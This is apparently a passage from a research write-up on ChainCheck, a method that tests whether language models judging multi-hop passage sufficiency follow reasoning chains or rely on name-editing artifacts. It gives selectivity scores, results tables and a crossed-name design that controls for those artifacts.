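selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

Suppose a system gives these scores on four questions:

| Question | Original | Consistent | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
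| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The original beats the broken version every time, so the ordinary score is a perfect 1. The consistent version beats the broken one on three of the four questions, so the chain effect is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The original also beats the consistent version on three of the four, so the edit effect is 0.25 and selectivity is 0. By this measure, the system reacts as strongly to harmless edits as to a broken chain, which the ordinary score does not show.

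### Patterns that did not hold up

The main experiments used several versions of Qwen3.8-27B. One, with no additional training, judged whether the passages were sufficient. The others were trained on MuSiQue to tell original passage sets from broken ones, either by adding a small classifier or by adjusting the model itself.

On MuSiQue, the edits affected the trained systems more than the broken chain did, while the broken chain had the larger effect on the untrained model. The simplest trained classifier had an ordinary score of 0.968, but its chain effect was −0.025 and its edit effect was 0.438. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, selectivity was again positive for the untrained model, but it was also positive for most of the trained systems.

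Han and colleagues then applied the same criteria to 2,276 new pairs from HotpotQA. These pairs shared no documents with one another, which made the estimates more reliable. Some of the results were:

| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest trained classifier | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, adjusted by training | 0.998 | 0.456 | 0.474 | −0.018 |
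| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.276 |

Neither pattern met its criterion. Only five of the six trained systems were clearly more sensitive to edits, and the untrained Qwen model's selectivity of 0.018 was too close to zero to count as positive. The ordinary score also predicts the other columns poorly, as Gemma had the lowest ordinary score of these four systems and by far the highest selectivity.

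The trained systems' selectivity is poor partly because the consistent version has two edited passages and the broken one has only one, so a system biased against edited text will tend to favor the broken version. Han and colleagues corrected for this by putting a third name in the first passage of the broken version, so that both versions had two edits. On HotpotQA, the trained systems' selectivity then ranged from −0.019 to 0.125, and the untrained Qwen model's rose to 0.171.

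### A high score without following the chain

A further experiment on 2,214 of the HotpotQA pairs tested how well a scorer could do using only the traces of editing. Llama-3.1-8B computed the probability of each passage's text separately. An unexpected name lowers that probability. Although this scorer never compares the passages, it ranked the original above the broken version with an AUC of 0.997.

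The 0.997 is consistent with the 0.568 from surface features, because replacing a name barely changes a passage's length or its overlap with the question, but a language model can detect that the name doesn't fit. The 0.997 shows that a system could score well on the test by detecting such names, but it doesn't show how the evaluated systems reached their scores.

To cancel out such clues, Han and colleagues used two substitute names in a crossed design:

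| Name in first passage | Name in second passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Reed | Adam Reed | Intact |
| Mark Lane | Mark Lane | Intact |
| Mark Lane | Adam Reed | Broken |
| Adam Reed | Mark Lane | Broken |

Every edited passage occurs once in an intact chain and once in a broken one. The crossed score compares each intact version with each broken one, averages the four win rates and subtracts 0.5, so the highest possible score is 0.5. A scorer that rates the passages separately and adds the ratings gets exactly 0. If it prefers Reed to Lane in the first passage, it wins the comparison where only the intact version has Reed there and loses the one where only the broken version does. Its preferences in the second passage cancel out in the same way.

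| Scorer | Original against broken, AUC | Crossed score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each passage | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Matching one name | – | 0.500 |
| The 11 evaluated systems | 0.732 to 0.998 | 0.308 to 0.484 |

All 11 systems were sensitive to whether the names agreed, which they could not have been if they rated each passage separately. But a program that only checked whether the bridge entity's name in the first passage matched the second passage's title got the maximum score, which none of the 11 systems reached. Though matching names is part of connecting two passages, it doesn't establish that either is relevant to the question, so a high crossed score doesn't prove multi-hop reasoning. All 11 systems also gave lower scores when an already broken chain was edited once more, so their scores still depended on the editing itself.

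### What ChainCheck cannot separate

Ideally, the comparison would include a broken chain with no trace of editing, but breaking the chain in a complete set of passages requires changing or removing something. The chain effect is therefore always measured on edited text, and a system might respond differently to passages that were incomplete from the start. No humans checked whether the edited passages read naturally. Three language models rated single passages without being told which were edited, and they rated the edited ones much less natural.

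Outside researchers can't check the most striking results (the 0.997, the 0.500 and the failed replication) because the HotpotQA pairs and the trained systems are not public. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA data are public. The scores also depended on how the software grouped examples for processing. Regrouping them changed one of Gemma's scores by 0.992, almost the whole scale, and Han and colleagues could not explain why. However, it changed the ranking in only 17 of 2,214 pairs.

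ChainCheck tests judgements of sufficiency, so its results don't show that editing traces inflate scores on tests where a model has to answer questions. In CofCA, for example, recognizing that a passage has been rewritten doesn't reveal which name in it is the answer. Editing traces are more likely to inflate scores on CRiT-QA, because its true chains are in rewritten Wikipedia passages and its false ones are in short paragraphs that a language model wrote from scratch. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that models might exploit differences in style. Trivedi and colleagues' passages-only test, which has a model pick out the supporting passages without seeing the question, would show whether those differences are enough to identify the true chain.
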